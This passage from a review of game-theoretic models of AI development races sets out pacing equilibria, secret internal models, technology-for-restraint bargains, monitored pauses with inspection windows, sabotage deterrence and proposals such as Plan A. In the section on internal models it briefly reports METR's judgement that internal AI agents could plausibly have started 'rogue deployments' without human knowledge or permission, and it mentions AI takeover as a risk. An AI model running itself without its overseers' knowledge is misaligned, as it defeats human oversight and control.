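If both race for ever, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. With a constant hazard λ, racing is worth

R = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

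The same formula covers a hazard that rises with distance if λ stands for the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make an endless race from the threshold worth the same amount. Comparing the two denominators shows that pacing is at least as good as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. Below this cutoff, joint pacing can't last, because either firm can secure at least R by racing, whatever its rival does. The rival can't go faster than full speed, so it can't push the frontier beyond the racing firm or hurt that firm's profits more than it would in a joint race.

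A second cutoff determines whether racing is a best reply to a rival that always races. For a firm that is level or behind, it always is. The rival sets the frontier, so slowing down would cost the firm profits and remove no risk. A leader is in a different position, because its own speed determines the danger. If it paces on the threshold while the follower races, it faces no risk and its profits grow at the rate gα − β for as long as it stays ahead. If it never lost its lead, this would be worth 1/(r + β − gα). Racing is at least as good when

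λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

The right-hand side is now the extra growth a leader gets from its own speed. It is larger than the first cutoff because a leader that slows down alone gives up growth without getting any restraint from its rival in return.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the risk deters no player, because it appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when each one deploys. Something similar happens in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only to a firm that is level with or behind a racing rival.

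Their main worked example has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The table applies the formulas to one hazard in each region.

| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces alone and never loses its lead | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.333 | only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.333 | both |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.333 | only pacing |

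The last column refers to Markov perfect equilibria, in which the firms' strategies depend only on their current positions and are best replies to each other from every position. The paper's example uses a hazard of 0.9. At that value, the firms are in an assurance game, and each would get 16 percent more if both paced than if both raced.

Other outcomes are possible if strategies can depend on the whole history. If the hazard is constant between the cutoffs and r + λ is less than α, both firms can do better than pacing by taking turns to develop at full speed while the other waits. Each firm earns enough during its own risky turn to make the next one worth waiting for, and both keep to the arrangement because breaking it would start an endless race. So firms choosing together wouldn't always choose the safe path. This can't happen in the worked example, because r alone is larger than α.

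Pacing also depends on where the firms start. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, and two firms are level and already past it. If they pause, they stay exposed and their profits don't grow until safety arrives. Equating the values of waiting and racing shows that they will pause only if safety will catch up within about 0.12 time units. Otherwise they race forever. Raising the hazard makes them willing to wait longer up to a point, but no constant hazard makes them wait more than about 0.34 time units. As in *Racing to Ruin*, firms in extreme danger have little left to protect. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they gave some weight to the harm to everyone else.

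### Slowing down alone

When racing and pacing are both equilibria, a firm might hope to move from one to the other by setting an example. Fudenberg and Koh test this with a small leader that starts on the threshold with a capability of 0.20. Its rival has a capability of 0.10, and the effective hazard is again 0.9.

If the leader paces at speed 1/2 while the rival races, the gap of 0.10 closes in 0.2 time units. During that time the leader faces no risk, and the present value of its profits shrinks at the rate r + β − gα = 3. By the time the rival draws level, a factor of e^(−0.6), or about 0.549, remains. If the rival then keeps racing and the former leader joins in, the slowdown has earned

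(1 − 0.549)/3 + 0.549 × 0.3448 = 0.3396.

Racing from the start would have earned the leader 0.3448, so it prefers not to slow down. A longer lead wouldn't help, because the total from slowing down is a weighted average of 1/3 and 0.3448, and a longer lead only gives more weight to 1/3.

The result changes if the rival follows the pacing rule and slows down once it catches up. The last term is then 0.549 × 0.4, and the leader earns 0.370. Both kinds of rival behave identically until they catch up, so the leader can't tell which kind it faces by watching it race.

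But the leader risks little by slowing down. It loses 0.0052 if the rival never slows down and gains 0.0251 if the rival does, so slowing down is worthwhile if the leader sees at least a 17 percent chance that the rival will do the same. The loss is small because the leader can resume racing as soon as it sees that the rival hasn't slowed down, which a firm that could stop only once couldn't do.

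In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm's commitment to caution makes its competitors more cautious too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's caution has no effect on a rival whose strategy is to race in every situation. Announcing a rule can still help in the middle region, because it may change what the rival expects. A firm that believes the other will pace when they are level will want to do the same, and neither needs to bind itself.

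### The threat to race again

Two equally capable firms at the threshold could also pace under a grim trigger, in which each firm paces until the other races, then races for good. When each firm sees the other's capability immediately, this works if and only if pacing together is worth at least as much to them as racing together.

The condition is necessary because each firm can always secure R, the value of a joint race, by racing. No punishment can push a firm below R, so no threat can keep it on a path worth less. The condition is sufficient because the punishment holds a defector to exactly R. With immediate detection, a defector gains no head start and gets R from the moment it defects, so it does at least as well by continuing to pace if P is at least R. With the profit function above, this again requires λ to be at least (1 − g)(α − β).

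Fudenberg and Koh prove the result for more general profit functions too. The firms must then prefer pacing to racing at every level of capability they will reach. An agreement that is profitable today can fail if both firms foresee a later point when they would rather race.

The threat also has to be credible. Suppose the firm that was let down holds back and ends up δ units of capability short of where racing would have taken it. That costs it at least αδ in the logarithm of its profits. In return, the frontier may be up to δ units lower. Because a race moves away from the threshold at speed 1 − g, this is at best like delaying the danger by δ/(1 − g) time units. If the hazard never exceeds λ_max, the delay lowers the total hazard the firm faces by at most λ_max × δ/(1 − g). Racing is therefore at least as good as holding back when

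λ_max ≤ (1 − g)α.

In the example, racing is an equilibrium if the hazard never exceeds 1, so a constant hazard of 0.9 meets the condition. This condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In Fudenberg and Koh's own example, the hazard rises by about 6.4 for every unit of distance and has no maximum, but its effective value is 0.9 and racing is still an equilibrium.

The danger has to be high enough to make pacing attractive and low enough to make the threat of a return to racing believable. Above the upper cutoff, that threat is not believable, but the firms do not need it because each firm's restraint no longer depends on how the other would respond.

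Under some conditions, Fudenberg and Koh can also put an upper bound on the probability of disaster when the firms haven't settled on any particular rule. When a firm pauses, its rival sets the frontier. The rival would lose its own profits in a disaster, so it has a reason to wait for safety. This gives the pausing firm some protection and guarantees it a minimum payoff. Any path with too much risk would give the firm less than that minimum, so it can't be an equilibrium. The bound applies to every finite date. It requires r to be greater than α and safety to advance at more than half of racing speed. The worked example narrowly fails the second condition because its g is exactly 1/2.

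### Internal models that rivals can't see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's capability immediately, but developers use their best models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh cite METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on this gap. For that report, METR, an outside evaluation group, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but competitors have no such access.

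Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it. Until a model is deployed, the rival can't see it, and it affects neither profits nor risk. If both firms have been pacing, one can start racing in secret, and the other will keep pacing for L time units. By then the secret racer leads by (1 − g)L, and it keeps that lead even if its rival races from that point on.

To find the longest lag at which pacing survives, take the values in the example and a constant hazard of 0.9. Start the clock when the first of the secretly developed models comes out, since the firm can't change its earlier profits. For L time units, its rival's deployed models still advance at speed g. The defector's expected profits, in present value, shrink at the rate

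r − α + βg + λ = 3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.4.

After that the rival's faster models are out too, and the rate is r − α + β + λ = 2.9. Defecting is therefore worth

(1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9.

With no lag this is 0.345, the value of a joint race. As the lag grows it rises towards 1/2.4, or 0.417. Pacing is worth 0.4, and the two are equal when

e^(−2.4L) = (1/2.4 − 0.4)/(1/2.4 − 1/2.9) ≈ 0.232,

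which gives L ≈ 0.61. At that lag, the defector's head start makes its profits about 36 percent higher than those of a firm in a level race.

The longest lag at which pacing can be sustained rises with the hazard, from 0.20 at a hazard of 0.7 to 0.35 at 0.8 and 1.5 at 0.99. At or above the upper cutoff of 1, pacing can be sustained with any lag, because a firm doesn't benefit from racing secretly even if the other never reacts. Both firms can then pace regardless of what they observe. Below the lower cutoff of 0.5, pacing can't be sustained, however short the lag.

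The length of these lags in months depends on the time unit. If the unit is a year, the tolerable lag of 0.61 is about seven months, but the firms discount the future at 300 percent a year and a race carries a 59 percent annual chance of disaster. If the unit is ten years, the tolerable lag is about six years and the discount rate is a more ordinary 30 percent a year.

Even a shorter lag makes pacing harder to begin. Both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag, and a firm that paces while its rival secretly races falls behind permanently. The next table compares a firm's two options at the start, racing forever or pacing until it sees the other firm race.

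| Lag L | Race while the rival paces | Pace while the rival races | Confidence needed that the rival will pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.345 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.316 | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.284 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.269 | 94% |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.265 | 100% |

With no lag, a firm risks nothing by trying to pace. At half the longest tolerable lag, it has to be more than three-quarters sure that its rival will pace too. So an agreement can be self-enforcing in theory and still be too risky for either firm to start.

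These results depend on how soon the rival learns of a new capability and reacts, so earlier disclosure helps even if deployment is no faster. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an embedded outside evaluator. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of how well the company's models predict text. He acknowledged that the measurements gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent.

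Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that such a measurement captures only pretraining, the first stage of building a model. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, are nearly the same by this measure because most of the progress between them came from later stages. A rival that watched only this figure would have concluded that OpenAI had made almost no progress.

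Other pressures could lengthen the lag. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports a debate at both companies about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some people favour selling products built on these models without releasing the models themselves. The developers would then earn money from capabilities that their rivals couldn't measure.

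That debate also casts doubt on the assumption that a model creates no risk until its release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". METR judged that internal AI agents in early 2026 could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. If the hazard of 0.9 began as soon as a firm developed a model, a secret racer would face L extra time units of danger before earning anything more. The value of defecting would be multiplied by e^(−0.9L) or less, and with these numbers it would stay below 0.4 at every lag. But an internal model can also speed up its developer's research before release, which makes secret racing more tempting.

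### Faster safety work, patience and leaders that race first

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the lower cutoff from 0.5 to 0.2 and the upper one from 1 to 0.4. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing would then be an equilibrium and racing wouldn't.

If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, faster safety work also makes racing safer, because racers leave the threshold behind more slowly. This second effect encourages racing, but Fudenberg and Koh show that the first effect is at least as strong as long as the hazard doesn't rise ever more steeply. However, even safety work that advances almost as fast as a racing firm may not eliminate the racing equilibrium, because firms then risk little by racing, though they also gain little. For example, with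 α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, racing remains an equilibrium at every g below 1 if the hazard rises by 3 for each unit of distance.

Patience helps when the hazard rises during a race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers that come later. With a constant hazard, patience affects the tolerable lag but not the cutoffs. At a hazard of 0.9, the tolerable lag is 0.98 with a discount rate of 2, 0.61 with a rate of 3, and 0.29 with a rate of 6. Danger may itself reduce patience. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites work by Growiec and Prettner in which greater existential risk makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in reducing that risk.

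A leader that intends to pause may still race first. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, safety advances at 0.9 times racing speed and the hazard rises by 4.8 per unit of distance, which puts the effective hazard just above the upper cutoff. The leader starts above the threshold. Another step forward would raise both its profits and the danger until safety caught up. The step raises profits at rate α while the leader is ahead, but at only α − β once the follower has caught up and can match the step.

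If the leader has a clear lead and the wait for safety is short, it would spend most of the wait alone in front, so an extra step can be worthwhile. As the leader moves further out, the wait grows longer and it would spend more of that time level with its rival. At some point another step is no longer worthwhile, and the leader pauses. A leader very close to the threshold pauses immediately, and one very far above it never does. With a constant hazard, the leader either slows down at once or races for ever, rather than advancing for a while and then pausing.

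A burst of speed by the leader therefore doesn't show that it has rejected pacing. If a rival mistook the burst for defection and began racing permanently, it would destroy an arrangement that both firms wanted.

### Who moves the threshold

In this model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. But real developers do much of the safety research themselves, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model the firms' main choice is how to divide resources between speed and safety. If a pause freed researchers to work on safety, the threshold would rise faster during the pause, and waiting would be more attractive than Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply.

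But firms might also leave safety work to each other. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm may delay entering a market to learn from its rivals' experiments. If people learn how to make AI safe partly by using it, a joint pause could also make the threshold move more slowly, and each firm could be waiting for knowledge that neither was producing.

The gap between the two speeds is also unlikely to stay fixed. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects that AI-driven research could bring a surge of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. He thinks AI will help with safety too, but probably not enough to match the full acceleration. Suppose the top development speed rises above 1 while safety stays at 1/2 and the hazard at 0.9. The gain in profit growth from joint racing is then (top speed − 1/2)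 × (α − β). Once the top speed passes 1.4, this gain exceeds the hazard, and pacing is no longer an equilibrium even if both firms see everything and want to cooperate.

The firms also know exactly where the threshold is, so they can't dispute whether they have crossed it. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, instead analyzes players whose unsafe activity threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. In equilibrium, they all choose the same level of activity, even if they value winning differently. The most reckless player alone determines which levels are possible in equilibrium.

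Polborn also finds that the main danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more reduces recklessness. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, however, spreading the same resources over more firms increases the risk. Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms, so their results can't settle the disagreement. But by their logic, if a third firm races past the other two, those two become followers and their restraint no longer reduces the risk.

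Several developers are close enough to the leaders for this to matter. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. If the leaders paused and a developer four months behind kept advancing at the leaders' previous speed, it would catch up in four months. If the leaders instead slowed to half that speed, catching up would take eight months.

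## Agreements between a leading state and a trailing one

A trailing state has bargaining power if it can catch up and so undo the leader's restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model an agreement in which the trailing state gives up research on the most dangerous kind of AI and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries that have renounced nuclear weapons use nuclear technology peacefully.

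### Technology in return for restraint

In the model, two states accumulate discoveries, and either can pay for research in any round. A new discovery at the frontier may be transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the state that made it and harms the other. Research also causes accidents that hurt both states. A discovery is worth α per round to a state that has it alone, and α/2 to each state if both have it.

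Under the agreement, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them never changes. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does any research, both race from then on, a threat known as a grim trigger. While the deal lasts, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gains knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because the laggard uses only technology the leader has already tested.

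Paying the laggard not to race can fail where sharing discoveries with it works. If the leader only pays money, each discovery widens the gap, and once the laggard has no real chance of catching up, the leader can stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and start racing before that point. The leader would foresee that and stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier stage, so the deal collapses. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep the agreement. Money can still work if discoveries come slowly, because the payments would last a long time.

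The size of the gap matters too. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the two states behave as follows.

| Laggard's distance behind | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | keeps the deal | races |
| 2 discoveries | keeps the deal | keeps the deal |
| 3 or more | stops sharing | keeps the deal |

A laggard only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up. When the gap is large, the leader defects instead. In the example, α is 0.9 and the discount factor is 0.95, so the leader gains about 8.6 by keeping one discovery to itself. If the laggard cannot overtake it, the leader loses only about 6.4 in the race that follows, through accidents and the laggard's slightly faster learning. The leader therefore shares only if it has some fear of losing. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 per round to 1, the leader breaks the deal at every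 gap.

This "Goldilocks" pattern appears when discoveries short of transformative AI are moderately valuable. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race even without an agreement. If they are worth too much, the two states can't sustain an agreement, whatever the gap between them.

Agreements don't always need perfect monitoring. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, but it can't exploit its discoveries openly and an accident would expose it. If transformative AI is many rounds away, or accidents are common or damaging, cheating isn't worthwhile even though the leader can't inspect anything. In another extension, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares one discovery at fixed intervals. This deal can also hold, but it collapses if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share when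 a transfer is due.

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to prohibit transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to being permanently divided from those that had them, and some of them could have built a bomb within a decade. The final 1968 text commits its parties to the fullest possible exchange of civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

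The treaty's success may have other causes, including the protection that nuclear powers offered their allies. Some scholars also deny that the treaty was a technology bargain, and some studies find that civilian assistance made recipients more likely to seek weapons. That danger would be greater in AI, where harmless knowledge is harder to separate from dangerous knowledge. In the model, every discovery the leader shares moves the laggard closer to transformative AI, and only the constant gap between them keeps the leader safe. Stafford and Trager leave open how states would measure that gap.

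### Pausing from behind

The forum post *Pause from behind losing heroically* argues that a laggard should sometimes pause without being paid to. If it will lose whatever it does, it may as well lose to a leader that has time to be careful. Once the laggard pauses, the leader can pause too without losing its lead, and resume if the laggard does.

The argument holds for the laggard only if four conditions are met. The first two are that it has no chance of catching up at current speeds and that the leader won't slow down enough on its own to change that. The third is that the laggard prefers a rival's victory to a takeover by AI. The fourth is that the first state to reach some critical capability gains control of the world, so a strong second place brings no benefit. The leader must be able to see if the laggard resumes development, and must be confident that the laggard could not overtake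 it by restarting or by trying a new technical approach.

Under those conditions, the laggard doesn't have to trust the leader, because any chance that the leader will respond is better than none. But the argument is sensitive to the first condition. Suppose the chance of AI takeover is 30 percent if both race and 20 percent if both pause. Suppose also that the leader will respond to a pause half the time, and that losing safely is worth half as much to the laggard as winning. The laggard then does better to race if its chance of winning is above about 7 percent. In Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model, where luck can overturn a lead, a laggard with a 27 percent chance of winning is harder to persuade than the leader.

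The post's conditions also conflict with Stafford and Trager's bargain, because a laggard that can't win has no threat it can use to make the leader share technology. It must rely on the leader's own wish to be careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's account, by contrast, the follower encourages restraint by racing to catch up.

One reply to the post objected that a superintelligence would be a new player with its own interests, so neither state could count on winning by building it. The post's author thought such a system would probably kill everyone quickly, which would make its interests hard to model usefully. By May 2026 the author had mostly abandoned the proposal, because progress might be too abrupt for the states to respond to each other and a short pause seemed far from enough to make superintelligence safe.

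### A pause with inspections

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan analyzes an agreed pause between a leading state and a follower that could catch up by cheating. He takes several inputs from a scenario in which the follower is six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from the spread of the leader's ideas, and this contribution shrinks as the gap closes.

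The leader can pause alone for up to 12 months without losing its lead. In Gan's simulations, such a pause lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent, while a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27 percent. A joint pause is valuable because it can last longer, and a 24-month joint pause lowers the chance to 7 percent. These results assume that the danger from both countries ends when one of them completes its development. If the follower instead continues its development to completion, the risk with a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent.

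A safety rule without a trigger tied to the rival's behavior can be harmful here. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader's own development causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader late in the race, when systems are most dangerous, and the less careful follower catches up.

To see whether states would accept a joint pause, Gan uses a game in which each can pause or advance. Survival is worth 1 to each state and control of the technology is worth another 4, which they split equally in a contested race or a joint pause. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs, the leader's first, are then:

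| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without monitoring, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each state's payoff would be 1.5 higher if both paused instead of racing, but each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

Now suppose the states first agree on a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make if one state were secretly advancing. Call a secret advance a breakout, and the time the other state has to respond the response window, w. The chance of a finding within the window is

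1 − e^(−mw).

If inspectors catch the breakout in time, the other state resumes development and each gets 1.0. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. Complying is worth at least as much as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw).

Rearranging gives e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, so mw must be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.0319 per month. This is surprisingly light monitoring, since a finding would take 31 months on average at that rate.

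Monitoring also reduces each state's payoff by 27m, and neither state will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. An agreement to pause can hold only if that much monitoring is enough to deter cheating. The two limits on m meet at a critical window of 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If a state has less time than that to respond, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would reduce its payoff by more than it gains from the agreement.

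Passing this test makes cheating unprofitable on average, but at the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the most the states would pay for. A government that cares about the worst case may find the agreement unacceptable, even if its rival has no incentive to break it.

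### The window shrinks during the pause

Both states keep building data centres while AI development is paused. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, and the research it can support doubles every year. If the follower starts a secret programme later in the pause, it has the same amount of progress to make but can make it faster.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed, m | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
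|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Cooperation can't continue after month 18.9, when the window passes its critical length. A joint race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 neither state would pay for the monitoring. Neither state has moved ahead, and the visible gap is the same as on the first day.

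The states can extend the agreement by changing its terms. If they also commit to equal safety research and verify it, a joint pause becomes less dangerous and cooperation can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader takes two months to respond by restarting its programme, the last workable date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

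These dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs, risks and monitoring costs without evidence to determine their values. His findings about how these inputs interact are more reliable. Gan also counts a breakout as successful as soon as the follower passes the frozen frontier. In the main simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day gets ahead, but the leader still finishes first after restarting on schedule at the end of a 36-month pause. A breakout is therefore dangerous only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a state could use it to attack or coerce its rival.

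The follower's strength matters more than how far behind it is. If it had as much computing power as the leader and relied only on its own research, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. No agreement would then be possible at the original monitoring cost, though one could start if monitoring cost half as much. Here Gan agrees with Stafford and Trager that close rivals find it harder to cooperate.

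However, a stronger leader sometimes makes cooperation harder to sustain. If the leader expected 60 percent of control instead of half, the follower would gain less from the agreement, and the agreement would last only until month 2.9. Stafford and Trager's bargain could help by giving the follower a larger share of the benefits. But shared technology might also help the follower's secret programme, a possibility that neither model includes.

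### Resuming development

In Gan's game, the threat to resume after a breach is credible because the state that complied gets a payoff of 1.0 by resuming and 0.6 by waiting. Resuming still raises the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 40 percent. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. A false alarm could end this pause, just as it would end one under a grim trigger.

The leader's threat to race isn't credible if racing is too dangerous. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those from his simulations, a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, and the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race too. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat credible. By month 10.4, the window has become too short. The agreement can therefore operate for only about four months, and it can't start at the beginning of the pause.

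Low risk creates a different problem because the states gain little from pausing. If uninterrupted development by the leader alone has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, both states would be willing to carry out a threat to resume from the first day, but the agreement still fails almost immediately. A threat to race works best at intermediate levels of danger, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing.

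### Threatening sabotage

A state could instead attack the offending programme. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this kind of deterrence in 2025 under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If any state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would respond with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. The three argued that the major powers are already in this position because sabotage is relatively easy, so the deterrence doesn't require a treaty.

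Sabotage has one clear advantage over resuming development, since it stops a dangerous project without starting another. Whether it deters cheating depends on how much damage it does. If an attack in Gan's game only forces the cheat to return to the pause, the cheat gets 2.5 if its rival detects it and 3.2 if not, so it loses nothing by trying. To deter as well as a race does, the attack must lower the cheat's payoff by a further 1.5. More destructive attacks deter better, provided the threat remains credible, but they also give the target more reason to retaliate.

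The attacker must be willing to accept that retaliation. If an attack always succeeds and restores the joint pause, it is worth 1.5 more than racing, before subtracting what the attacker loses by attacking. If it succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to a race, the advantage is only 0.75. A state that expected to lose more than this advantage through retaliation would prefer to race. But a state that thought its survival was at stake might attack even at the risk of nuclear war.

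*Against racing to AGI* counts preventive war among the main dangers of an AI race and favours deterrence only if states design it carefully. A bid for dominance is a particularly weak trigger for deterrent action because it is harder to define than a breach of a written limit, and the two sides may disagree about whether an ordinary commercial project counts as one. If one side mistakes permitted research for such a bid, it responds by attacking rather than by resuming its own programme.

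### Plan A and the destruction of computing power

The most detailed proposal of 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (also called Plan A), combines inspections with a form of sabotage that both sides prepare in advance. It is a scenario that its creators recommend rather than predict. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's summary, they reach the agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040.

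Each country declares its computing power and opens its data centres to auditors. Developers train AI only in audited facilities and publish their research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that controlling new chips would be easy, because the few companies that design or make them are in the United States, China or countries under their strong influence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects the initial verification equipment to cost less than $10 billion and add at most about 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with him.

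*A short summary of AI 2040* argues that a complete pause would probably collapse within years or decades, and that a longer pause gives secret projects more time to succeed. Plan A therefore lets AI improve gradually rather than halting it permanently. The improvement comes mainly from more computing power, while the plan holds back advances in software.

That choice makes the timing in Gan's example important. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI progress five times as fast. Forethought calculates from this that a burst that would once have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A two-week window would require about 15 times as much monitoring as the states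 in Gan's example would pay for.

Much of that growth comes before the five-year pause. After 2034, the plan's growth in computing power slows to between 1.3 and 2 times a year, compared with four times in Gan's example. If the last workable date scaled with the growth rate, the middle of that range would move that date from 18.9 months to about 57, just short of the planned 60. But Plan A also makes the countries more alike. By 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's computing power and China 20 percent, and both would have access to the same published research. In Gan's formula, a follower that has half the leader's computing power and relies on its own research must start at least 7.3 months behind for an agreement to be possible, and open research would make such a gap hard to maintain.

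Plan A proposes Mutually Assured Compute Destruction as the response to a breach. The United States would put its new data centres in places such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them encrypted permission. If either country cheated, the other could destroy its computing power without bombing its home territory, which would lower the risk of a wider war.

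Forethought doubts that a country would detect a breach and act in time, and doubts even more that it would choose to act. If China responded to an American breach by destroying American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. China would lose infrastructure, while the United States might already have copied its best systems elsewhere. The exchange would also leave each country with mostly the chips it had stored before the deal, cutting China's computing power from roughly half of America's to a tenth. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and with them a large part of both economies.

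Forethought suggests programming reliable AI systems to strike without human approval. Like the delegation Schelling described, this would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm would do much more harm. A slower but safer remedy is to limit computing power but let software advance. The AI Futures Project's follow-up post *Plan A* notes that this version would address the objection and be easier to enforce, but Forethought points out that advances in software may be less safe and could leak to secret projects.

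In its scenario, the AI Futures Project puts a secret project's chance of victory below 10 percent and concludes that no country would try one. A reader replied that China would still benefit from signing the agreement and cheating, because the agreement would slow the United States either way.

Gan's payoffs show that the disagreement depends on what follows a failed attempt to cheat, because a low chance of success deters cheating only if failure has consequences. Complying is worth 2.5. If a failed project leads to a race, an attempt with a 10 percent chance of success is worth only 1.22. If the other country never finds the failed project, or finds it and continues the pause, the same attempt is worth 2.57 before its costs.

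A badly run pause could also leave everyone worse off. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that such a pause could use up the leader's advantage and the political support for a later pause, while leaving more computing power ready for a faster race. According to the post, a simple slowdown would still probably be better than none.

### A treaty that starts at a danger threshold

The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024. Its signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would decide when that point had been reached. A developer could continue if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a limit such as 0.002 percent a year, the figure the proposal gives for nuclear reactors.

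This is a capability trigger that binds all signatories at once. A critic on LessWrong asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to stop there. In Gan's model, racing first only moderately reduces the time available to respond to cheating. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to a low of 9.9 months if both countries race at full speed.

Deciding when to activate the treaty is a bigger problem. A trailing state might want to declare early that the threshold had been reached, while a state about to win might want to deny it. The exemption would also require a developer to establish odds of one in 50,000 a year for a kind of accident that has never happened. Almost any advanced training might have to stop if regulators applied that standard strictly, and the trigger would restrain nobody if they accepted weak evidence.

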